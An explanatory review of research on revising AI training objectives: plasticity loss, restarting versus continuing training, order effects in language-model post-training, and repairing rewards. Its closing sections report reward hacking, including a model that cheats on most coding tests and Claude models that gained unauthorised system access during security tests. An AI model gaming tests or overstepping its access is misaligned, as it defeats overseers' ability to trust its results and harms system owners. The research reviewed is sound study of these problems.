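|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

When the agent made the usual one update per step, resets didn't help and may have done harm. They mainly helped by letting the agent train much more on each piece of data without overfitting. How much primacy bias matters therefore depends on how intensively a developer trains on early data.

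The reward stayed the same in all of these experiments. The robot always had to run, and only its experience changed as it reached new situations. The results show that early training can damage later learning under one reward. The same damage may also hamper a policy after its objective is revised, but these experiments didn't test that. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on *plasticity*, a network's remaining ability to learn something new.

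### How networks lose plasticity

According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), a network that has lost plasticity may fail to fit new training data, or may fit it but do badly on unseen cases. Loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it already had.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) gives a simple example from the Atari game Up n Down. One network had to estimate the value of game situations under a series of different policies. It took longer and longer to fit each new problem unless it started again with new parameters, even though the problems were closely related and learning one might have been expected to help with the next. This example is more relevant than most to revising a reward, which also gives a network new values to fit.

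Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested the effect over thousands of tasks. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, with a new pair for each task. Each task had 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures. The network got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

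In another test, they taught a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, and at each stage trained a new network from scratch on the same pictures for comparison. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds of object it began to hurt. By 100, the original network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's.

For reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues used a simulated ant that had to walk forwards, and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. But long training was enough to cause a collapse even when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps, then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode.

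Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity.

- **Inactive units.** Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If the input is negative for every example, the unit's output doesn't respond to small changes in its incoming weights, so training stops adjusting them. In a test with handwritten digits, up to 25% of units had died in this way after 800 tasks.
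- **Growing weights.** Large weights can make the error change much more steeply in some directions than in others. Training steps small enough to be safe in the steep directions then make little progress in the shallow ones.
- **Collapsing features.** The units in a layer become redundant, so the layer represents fewer distinct features of its input. The *effective rank* measures this as

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right),$$

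where $p_k$ is the share of the layer's activity along its $k$th independent direction. Four equally active directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2. A new task may depend on distinctions that such a layer barely represents.

These three measures don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without clearly worsening any of them. Dohare and colleagues also note that plasticity loss may not occur when there are only a few tasks. Revising a reward once or twice is much less demanding than their 2,000-task test.

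Too little exploration can be a simpler explanation for slow adaptation than lost plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated robot arm learned to reach for targets, and then the experimenters locked one of its joints. By then the policy was adding little random variation to the arm's movements. Restoring that variation to its original level once, without resetting the rest of the network, gave a mean reward of 0.045 over 30 runs, while policies without this change averaged slightly below zero. A developer can try this before concluding that the network has lost plasticity.

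### Plasticity in language models

Most of these networks are tiny compared with language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle, in some cases dozens of times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

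More training on the other languages generally helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The number of language blocks before this decline began was roughly

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict that it would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion, so the second model is seven times as large but lasts only five times as long.

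A model learns Vietnamese best at the point where the decline starts, so a model just past that point is still close to its peak. The effects were also small. Before the decline, the largest model had improved by just over 1.5% on its result after the first cycle. The study didn't compare these models with untrained ones, so it can't show that an experienced model learns worse than a fresh one. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching languages wasn't necessary for a decline.

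Fine-tuning a finished model on a few tasks seems to do less damage. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, going through each dataset 20 times. Later tasks became only mildly harder to fit.

Very long fine-tuning can be more harmful. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate worked mathematics solutions, using either 2 or 32 passes through the solutions, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained for 32 passes scored slightly higher on a mathematics test, 15.8 against 15.2. But the entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, had fallen from 0.184 to 0.024. Reinforcement learning then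 improved it much less, so choosing the model with the higher initial test score would have meant choosing the one that was harder to improve.

### Another sense of "primacy bias"

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use "primacy bias" to mean that a model relies on what it learned in pre-training during later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as a mark for a correct final answer. As a result, it improves mostly on problems it could already handle. Nikishin and colleagues used the term for overfitting to the first data in a single reinforcement learning run. A remedy for one problem may not suit the other, since replacing all of a language model's parameters with random ones would also erase its knowledge of language.

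Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. They dropped the problems it never solved after this training and sorted the rest by how often it solved them. They then trained separate copies of the model on problems of different difficulty. Rewards rose meaningfully on the easy problems but hardly at all on the hard ones, even for copies trained only on hard problems.

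To see which problems a model could solve at all, they gave it 128 attempts at each. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{128}.$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts therefore has a 72% chance of getting credit for it. The table shows these scores, in percent, after 512 training steps. Llama-3.2-3B is another model of similar size.

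| Model and training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, all | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama, no further training | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama, all | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on all the problems lowered every score, so the models could solve a narrower range of problems afterward. Training on hard problems scored higher than training on all the problems in all six comparisons, but it beat the original model in only three, by at most 1.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so gains that small could be chance. When Nguyen and colleagues extended Qwen's training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, it solved more of the problems that the original model couldn't, but it could no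 longer solve some easier ones, and its overall score fell.

None of this tests a change from one reward to another, because the earlier stage was pre-training. It suggests, though, that a revised reward will work best when it favours something the model can already do sometimes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides more direct evidence from small language models trained on a puzzle game in which a familiar action may stop working and a new one is needed. Reinforcement learning for language models often compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so a group can teach the new action only if at least one attempt uses it and succeeds. If one attempt in 10,000 does so, only about 1.6 of every 1,000 groups of 16 will contain a success. The expected number of groups containing a success, calculated from the original model, predicted which of 400 training runs learned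 the new action. When the new action was rare enough, reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

Before revising a reward, a developer could make the same estimate by sampling the current model and counting how often its answers would score highly under the new reward.

### What each remedy discards

Remedies for lost plasticity have to remove some of what a network has learned, but they differ in what they remove.

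| Remedy | What it discards | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Resets (Nikishin and colleagues) | Some or all of the network's parameters | The replay buffer |
| Continual backpropagation (Dohare and colleagues) | The least-used units, a few at a time | The rest of the network |
| Pulling weights back towards the starting model (Liu and colleagues) | Part of what fine-tuning changed | Pre-training and the rest of the fine-tuning |
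| Selective forgetting (Falzari and Sabatelli) | Precision in parameters that matter little to the current data | The parameters that matter most to it, and the replay buffer |

*Continual backpropagation* scores each unit by the size of its output and outgoing weights. It slowly and steadily replaces the lowest-scoring units with new ones that have random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so they don't disturb what the network already does. In the object recognition test, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and the experienced network no longer fell behind the fresh one. But the method keeps heavily used units, some of which may support the old behaviour after a revision.

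For their over-trained language model, Liu and colleagues averaged its parameters with those of the model from before fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the method halves every change that fine-tuning made, then returns the units most responsible for overconfident predictions to their earlier values. Reinforcement learning improved the resulting models more than it improved the over-trained ones. Unlike a random reset, this method keeps the knowledge from pre-training, but it also restores any unwanted behaviors that fine-tuning had removed.

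A simpler method, L2 regularisation, pulls all weights towards zero. It helped in many of Dohare and colleagues' tests, but Nikishin and colleagues tried eleven strengths of it on the robot that had overfitted its first 100 steps, and none worked. This may be because the damage in Dohare's tests built up over many tasks, while the robot's came from extreme overfitting at the start. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 50 remedies and found that general regularisation techniques often beat methods designed for reinforcement learning.

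*Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (Falzari and Sabatelli, 2025) adds random noise to the network's parameters every ten updates. It estimates how sensitive the network is to each parameter on the current batch of data and scales the noise roughly by that sensitivity to the power of −1/4, so a parameter with 16 times the sensitivity gets half the noise. In five runs on each task, a simulated humanoid had an average return of 150 with this method, 120 with resets and 95 with neither. A four-legged robot had 850, 780 and 650. On one simpler task, the agent failed to learn with either remedy.

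Keeping more of what an agent has learned can be better if conditions change gradually or old ones return. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) found that methods for preserving earlier learning outperformed resets and continual backpropagation when simulated environments drifted slowly. In one environment, the rewards for reaching two coloured boxes also swapped and later swapped back, so knowledge from an earlier phase became useful again.

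### Why a reset needs new reward labels

If the reward function changes, a reset removes the old values from the network but leaves the old rewards in the buffer. The reset network will then learn the old values again from those rewards, much as DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at T1. Selective forgetting has the same problem, because it uses batches from the buffer to decide which parameters to protect.

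The developer should therefore apply the new reward function to every stored step before training the new network. This is straightforward if the new reward depends only on what the buffer recorded. If a robot's new reward includes a penalty for energy use but the buffer didn't record energy use, the developer has to estimate it or discard those steps. If the reward depends on people's judgement, someone has to judge the old behaviour again, or at least a sample of it.

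Correct labels still don't guarantee that the data are useful. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiment, a newly initialised network learned well from a failing agent's experience, but both were trained on the same reward. Experience gathered under an old reward may contain very few examples of what the new one favours.

### Comparing an experienced policy with a fresh one

To show that training on an old reward harms later learning, an experiment has to compare the trained policy with a fresh one on the new reward. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) came close to this comparison, using 24 simulated robot tasks that a network could learn almost perfectly from scratch. In 780 runs, they trained a network on one task, then on a second, and compared its success on the second with that of a network trained only on that task.

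The results depended heavily on the pair of tasks and on the algorithm. With SAC, earlier training rarely did any harm when either task involved moving a plate. The harm was generally greater with PPO. In one sequence, both algorithms completely failed to learn to push an object past a wall after learning to sweep one into a hole, although both could learn the pushing task from scratch. The same networks then did much better at closing a window, which suggests they hadn't generally lost the ability to learn. Four remedies for plasticity loss didn't solve the problem. What the networks learned from the sweeping task seems to have interfered with learning the pushing task. But these tasks differ in their objects and movements as well as their rewards, so the results don't isolate the effect of a revised reward.

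*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also compared networks that continued from one round to the next with networks that started again each round. The continuing networks fell behind, but the change between rounds was in the agent's input, not the reward.

There is also evidence that training on one reward can help a model learn the next. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on a game that rewarded one sequence of two answers. A second set of copies received the same rewards regardless of their answers, and a third received none. All of them then learned a new version of the game, with targets that included the old sequence and its reverse. Averaged over four targets, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by 4 percentage points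 more than those whose rewards hadn't, and did so in all eight pairs. The copies without rewards learned about as fast as the second group, so the difference came mostly from a benefit to the first. However, the earlier training lasted only 64 updates, and every copy had already practised the reversed sequence in a separate game.

In the LoCA results, where only the reward changed, earlier training also made later learning easier for four of the five methods and made almost no difference for the fifth. But those agents learned on a small grid, so the results are weak evidence about what happens to a large network after long training.

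The evidence therefore shows that a policy trained on an old reward can do worse on its successor than a fresh policy, but not that it generally will. The risk is greater after very long or intensive training, or when the old and new tasks conflict. A better test would train one network for a long time on the old reward, start another from scratch, and give both the same amount of training on the new reward in an otherwise unchanged environment. Any stored experience would need new reward labels. Repeating the test with different lengths of earlier training would show when, if ever, that training becomes a disadvantage.

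## Continuing a training run or starting again

When an objective changes, a developer can keep training the old network or start again with a new one. OpenAI did both with OpenAI Five, its system for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The first network trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and on 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

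*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why the task kept changing during those ten months. Valve, the game's developer, released new versions with new items and a different map. The team gradually replaced hand-written rules with decisions made by the network. It also changed the training setup, including the reward, the network's size and what the network could observe.

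### Carrying the old network across

Training a new network after every change would have taken too long, so the team altered the trained network to fit the new task while trying to keep its play the same. It called this *surgery*. The team completed more than twenty surgeries, and many other attempts failed.

Ideally, the new network would choose every action with the same probability as the old one. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $E$ the program that turns it into numbers for the network, and $\pi$ the policy, with hats marking the new versions. The condition is then

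$$\hat\pi(\hat E(s))=\pi(E(s))\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a + 3b from two observations, and the team adds a third observation, c. If c starts with a weight of zero, the unit still produces the same number, and training can later change that weight if c is useful. A network expanded so that its outputs stay the same keeps all its skill, but also any habits that suited only the old game.

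The team couldn't always meet the condition exactly. When it enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters in August 2018, it had to give the new connections random values small enough not to harm play. It also had no good way to remove parts of the network. Early on, the team had randomly varied how much the heroes shared their rewards and given the network the current setting as an input. It soon dropped the idea, but 128 parameters that encoded the setting stayed in the network. A team member later found that replacing them with zeros produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one.

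A sudden change could damage unrelated skills. When the team first gave the network control of "buyback", a move that returns a dead hero to the game, the network used it badly. Its whole strategy then adapted to games in which both sides misused buyback, and it became a much weaker player. The team avoided this by introducing a new move in a small share of training games and slowly raising the share to 100%.

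### What the second run showed

After the match, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch, using only the final version of the game and the final code. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing used | 770, up to the match | 150 |
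| Time on the last major version of the game | 17 days | The whole run |
| Games won against the other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it, whereas the first network had levelled off at a lower skill. Berner and colleagues point out that Rerun avoided the first run's "tortuous route" of changing rules, altered parameters and experiments with the training settings. They still defend surgery because a fresh run took two months, so training one after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this a naive comparison, because they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a new run. Surgery also gave them a strong player at all times for testing features that matter only at a high level.

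The comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by continuing, because Rerun used code and settings that the team had worked out during the first run, so nobody could have trained it in June 2018. A cleaner test would have trained a copy of OpenAI Five with the same settings for another 150 petaflop/s-days on the final version of the game. The first network might have caught up, or it might have lost some of its ability to learn, which the team didn't measure. OpenAI's published learning curve doesn't settle this either, because OpenAI rated early versions of the network on the final version of the game, which put them at a disadvantage.

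Rerun also provides little evidence about changed rewards. The developers designed the reward at the start and made only minor adjustments when the game changed. The largest known change was to "team spirit", the share of its reward that each hero pooled with its teammates. It rose from 0.3 to 1 in the original run, but it also rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in Rerun, so the two runs differed far more in the games they had played than in the rewards they had received.

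In one respect, the first run benefited from its history. Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. The researchers added it to the first run only after team spirit had reached 1, and it caused no trouble. When they included it from the beginning of a new run, the agents' skill began to fall, whereas skill kept rising when they banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the network to learn reliable value estimates. Starting again therefore doesn't remove order effects, because the parts of a task still have to be introduced in some order.

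### When continuing is cheaper

Suppose a developer expects $n$ revisions. A fresh run costs $R$ in computing and takes $D$ months, and each month of delay costs $v$. A single continued run costs $C$ in total, including its own delay, but each revision leaves the network short of what a fresh one could do, by an amount worth $s$ on average. Continuing is cheaper than restarting every time if

$$C+ns<n(R+vD).$$

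For OpenAI Five, with $n=20$, the left side is $770+10v+20s$ and the right side is $3{,}000+40v$. Continuing was therefore the better choice unless each revision did damage equivalent to more than about 112 petaflop/s-days plus six weeks of delay. The actual damage was much smaller, because one fresh run at the end removed all of it in 150 petaflop/s-days and two months, or 7.5 petaflop/s-days and three days per revision. Continuing through the changes and restarting once took 920 petaflop/s-days and 12 months of training, and produced the better player.

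The team could also have saved up its changes and made five fresh runs, adding four changes in each. These runs would have used 750 petaflop/s-days of compute and taken ten months, about the same as the continued run. But the team would have waited two months to learn whether each batch worked, and its early restarts would probably have needed more compute than Rerun, which benefited from everything the team had learned.

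Delay before a deadline can do far more harm than a fixed monthly cost suggests. OpenAI moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before playing OG. After 13 days of training, Rerun had a skill rating of 210, while the version that beat OG had 254. A lead of about 8 points on that scale means winning 80% of games, so a network that had started again eight days before the match would have lost almost every game to the one that played.

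### Several objectives in sequence

Language model developers can restart from more points. They can return to the pre-trained model, or to a copy saved after any later stage, without repeating pre-training. The later stages usually have different objectives, so a model's objective has already been revised several times before anyone uses it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains a common training order for models that act as agents. The model first learns to imitate good examples, because reinforcement learning has nothing to grade until the model can make valid attempts. It is then trained on preferences, so that it has manners and safety limits before reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. Otherwise, reinforcement learning may trade those limits away for a slightly higher completion rate.

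Training a model by imitation after reinforcement learning tends to undo the earlier gains. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that imitation changed the parameters in every layer much more than reinforcement learning did, which may overwrite what the model learned from reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that, for the same improvement on a target task, imitation caused larger losses on other tasks than reinforcement learning did. The source of the examples also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model after both imitated solutions from a larger Qwen model. On one science test, the Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

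How much a model forgets also depends on the two objectives and their order. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of preferences and then another. They measured its *margin* on the first set, meaning how much more strongly it favoured the better answers than the original model did.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on the first, before second stage | After second stage | Change |
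|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | −69% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | −24% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | −7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | −22% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | +20% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | +98% |

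On HH-RLHF, the model that learned harmlessness first scored higher on both objectives. It favoured the better answer more than the original model did on 61.4% of harmlessness pairs and 57.8% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 59.7% and 55.4% for the other order. The differences are small, but the two models had trained on the same data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the second stage of training improved results on the first objective in both orders, so training on a new objective doesn't always make a model lose what it learned from the last one.

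A training stage can also completely erase the gain from an earlier one. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes answers and a larger teacher model scores every token. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a set of mathematics and science tests to 38.5%, close to its teacher's 42.1%. Distillation then lowered the score to 28.4%, although the student's predictions were moving closer to the teacher's. A student that had skipped reinforcement learning finished at 29.2%, and one that had first briefly imitated the teacher finished at about 35%.

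Losses are often modest, and some are easy to reverse. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies that found drops of about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when preference training followed imitation, and about 10% after repeated fine-tuning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that part of such a drop is "spurious forgetting", where the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task. In that case a little more training may be enough. Where the loss is real, going back to an earlier copy may work better. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning recovered some of the general reasoning ability a model had lost during long imitation, but the result usually wasn't better than the best copy saved during imitation.

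### Drifting back towards pre-training

Further training can also bring back behaviour from before any of these stages. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency *elasticity*. They fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. The error was lower when a later copy imitated an earlier one in all 27 comparisons. For one 7-billion-parameter model it was 0.167 in that direction and 0.235 in the other, though in another case the two differed by only 0.0002. Part of the gap may arise because earlier copies produce text that is easier to predict.

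In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested how well training holds up when a developer reverses it. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first, then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model returning to its pre-training behaviour and settling there. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

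Their explanation is that a model fits its largest dataset most firmly. In their theory, if the pre-training data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data on the order of a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. But the theory assumes a particular statistical distribution and treats all the data as if the model had learned them together. The experiments also used models that are small by current standards and deliberately trained them on the opposite of what they had learned, so a mild revision might cause much less drift. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the new data and is strongest for examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

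A developer who continues from an aligned model should therefore test again for behaviour that earlier stages had removed, even if the new objective has nothing to do with it. Restarting from the pre-trained model doesn't avoid this work, because the developer has to repeat the alignment stages.

### Keeping what is temporary out of the network

One way to prepare for later revisions is to store less task-specific information in the model's parameters. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) train a model's parameters by reinforcement learning while a second language model reads the first model's failed attempts and rewrites its instructions. The instructions can change quickly, so they can hold details that matter only for the current task. At the same reward, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70% lower.

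In the main test, the researchers switched an 8-billion-parameter model to a new task every 200 steps. The model first checked claims against Wikipedia, then predicted the output of computer programs, then answered physics questions. During the 200 steps on the second task, accuracy on that task rose from 18.5% to a peak of only 21.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning, but reached 39.8% with fast-slow training. The table shows accuracy on the second task at the end of the whole run, with three other methods for comparison.

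| Method | Accuracy on predicting program output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With examples from earlier tasks mixed in | 19.1% |
| With a penalty for leaving the original model | 20.2% |
| With instructions rewritten once per task | 34.2% |
| Fast-slow training | 40.6% |

All five methods kept about the same accuracy on the first task, so forgetting doesn't explain the differences. Limiting how far the parameters moved didn't help on its own, but rewriting the instructions even once closed most of the gap. The advantage on this task seems to come mainly from the instructions. Even when this is the only task, models learn it about three times as fast with fast-slow training, so the earlier task doesn't fully explain the gap.

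Another test gives better evidence that the parameters themselves stayed adaptable. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model with each method on mathematics, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train both on a harder version of the claim-checking task. The score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning throughout fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there. The fast-slow model did nearly as well as a model that had skipped the mathematics stage. When physics came first, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, 24.2% against 19.9%. In a series of six easier tasks, with a switch every 100 steps, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned all six. All of these tasks rewarded correct answers, so none of the switches reversed what the model had learned before.

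### The same new objective from different starting points

*Path dependence* means that a final result depends on the order of earlier objectives as well as on the last one. Two developers with equal scores can therefore need very different amounts of work to adapt when a benchmark changes. Acikgoz and colleagues trained some copies of a model by imitation and others by on-policy distillation. The imitation-trained copies were slightly more accurate at first. After 260 steps of the same reinforcement learning, however, they scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, while the distilled copies scored between 38.5% and 43.1%. A benchmark's maintainers could not have predicted from the earlier scores which group would do worse in the next stage.

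On Kaplow's view, developers should bear the risk that a training method suits the next objective badly, because they chose it. That is reasonable when they could have known the risk, but less so when researchers discover the effect only after training ends. Some developers also have no way to restart. A small company that fine-tunes another firm's open-weight model can go back only to copies the firm has released, while the firm can return to any copy it has kept.

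Maintainers can't equalise these histories, but they can limit their effect by giving enough notice for a fresh run. With less notice, every developer has to continue from its existing model, which favours those whose models happen to adapt well. A project like OpenAI Five could have restarted with two months' notice, but not with two weeks'. Longer notice also helps newcomers, who can train only for the final objective and use what earlier developers have published, much as Rerun benefited from the lessons of the first run.

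The purpose of a comparison determines whether it should account for the models' training history. A customer choosing a model needs to know how well it works now, regardless of how it was trained, but a researcher comparing training methods needs to start them from the same copy of a model, or the result may reflect an earlier stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models in five different sequences of stages, since a single sequence can't separate a stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages.

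## Repairing an objective that agents exploit

Reward hacking is a common reason for revising a reward, because once a policy has found an exploit, training makes it more frequent. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model shifted to an exploit when it couldn't get enough reward by solving problems correctly.

The largest companies had to deal with this in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both named their reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and graders that models train on, as a source of the problem. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude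 took unauthorized actions* (2026). In December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covered a report that found both companies' newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Whether gains from exploits deserve protection

Designers never intended the objective to reward exploits, so revoking the gains from one only removes credit for work that nobody did. On Kaplow's reasoning, revoking those gains also discourages agents from searching for flaws.

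This reasoning assumes that people can tell an exploit from honest work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that passed the tests a model could see. Some of these programs then failed hidden tests, which could mean that the model had gamed the visible tests or made an ordinary mistake. A second model judged which programs were exploits, and the researchers compared its verdicts with people's. Agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A maintainer who cancelled every flagged result would probably cancel some honest ones, so developers need a way to contest the decision.

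A developer can also profit from an exploit without knowing it. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the tests. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate these examples, and then trained with reinforcement learning, cheated in 96% of its answers. It would be unfair to call a developer who used such examples in good faith a cheat, but the developer isn't entitled to the resulting marks, because the model didn't solve the problems.

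Some objectives don't have a single intended purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated a traveller who earns more for arriving cheaply and an airline whose contract forbids some ways of doing so. The traveller's objective may reward an unusual itinerary that the airline wanted to prevent, so people have to decide whose purpose counts before they call it an exploit.

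Rule-makers may also tolerate a loophole for years. The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 governs how generic drugs reach the American market. As Liu and colleagues recount, Congress restricted one way of delaying generic competitors in 2003, and the Supreme Court opened another to antitrust challenges in 2013. Bills against further tactics still hadn't passed in 2026. On Brown's theory, a company that used such a tactic openly might argue that the government's long inaction led it to expect the rules to stay the same. But inaction is weaker grounds for that expectation than an assurance would be, and public debate about reform is a sign that the rules may change.

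Because the practice was tolerated for so long, the company has a good argument against fines for what it did while the practice was lawful. But that doesn't justify keeping the loophole open, because it continues to harm patients. Similarly, a maintainer who let teams search the web for two years could ban searching from now on and keep their old scores, labelled as earned under the old rules.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

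Developers usually repair a reward by hand, by watching what a policy does, editing the reward and training again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated this. They keep the reward that a person wrote and train a network to supply a correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

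The correction can depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. It has to change which policy is best, which potential-based additions like those Ng and colleagues studied cannot do.

Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. The method then pairs runs of that policy with runs of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and asks which run in each pair is better. If the two runs have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model assumes that a judge prefers the first with probability

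$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

The network adjusts $g$ to make the judge's actual choices more probable, and the next round starts with the corrected reward.

In one test, the written reward for managing a pandemic left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the trained policy kept strict restrictions even when infections were low. Suppose a run of that policy has a total reward of 10 and a run of the reference policy has 6. The formula gives the reference run only a 2% chance of being preferred, yet the judge prefers it. Lowering the trained policy's total by 5 or raising the reference policy's total by 5 would increase that chance to 73%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the trained policy's total, because exploits usually come from rewards that are too high. Raising the other total would also increase the reward for the reference policy's mistakes. Where the written reward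 already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries not to change it. The method weakens both tendencies over the rounds, in case the written reward has other kinds of error.

The method produced better policies than the reference policy in all four test environments: simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and a small gardening game. After the first round of comparisons, no rival method beat it. It also needed far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward from scratch. But a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, and a person comparing two long runs might overlook the fault that needs correcting.

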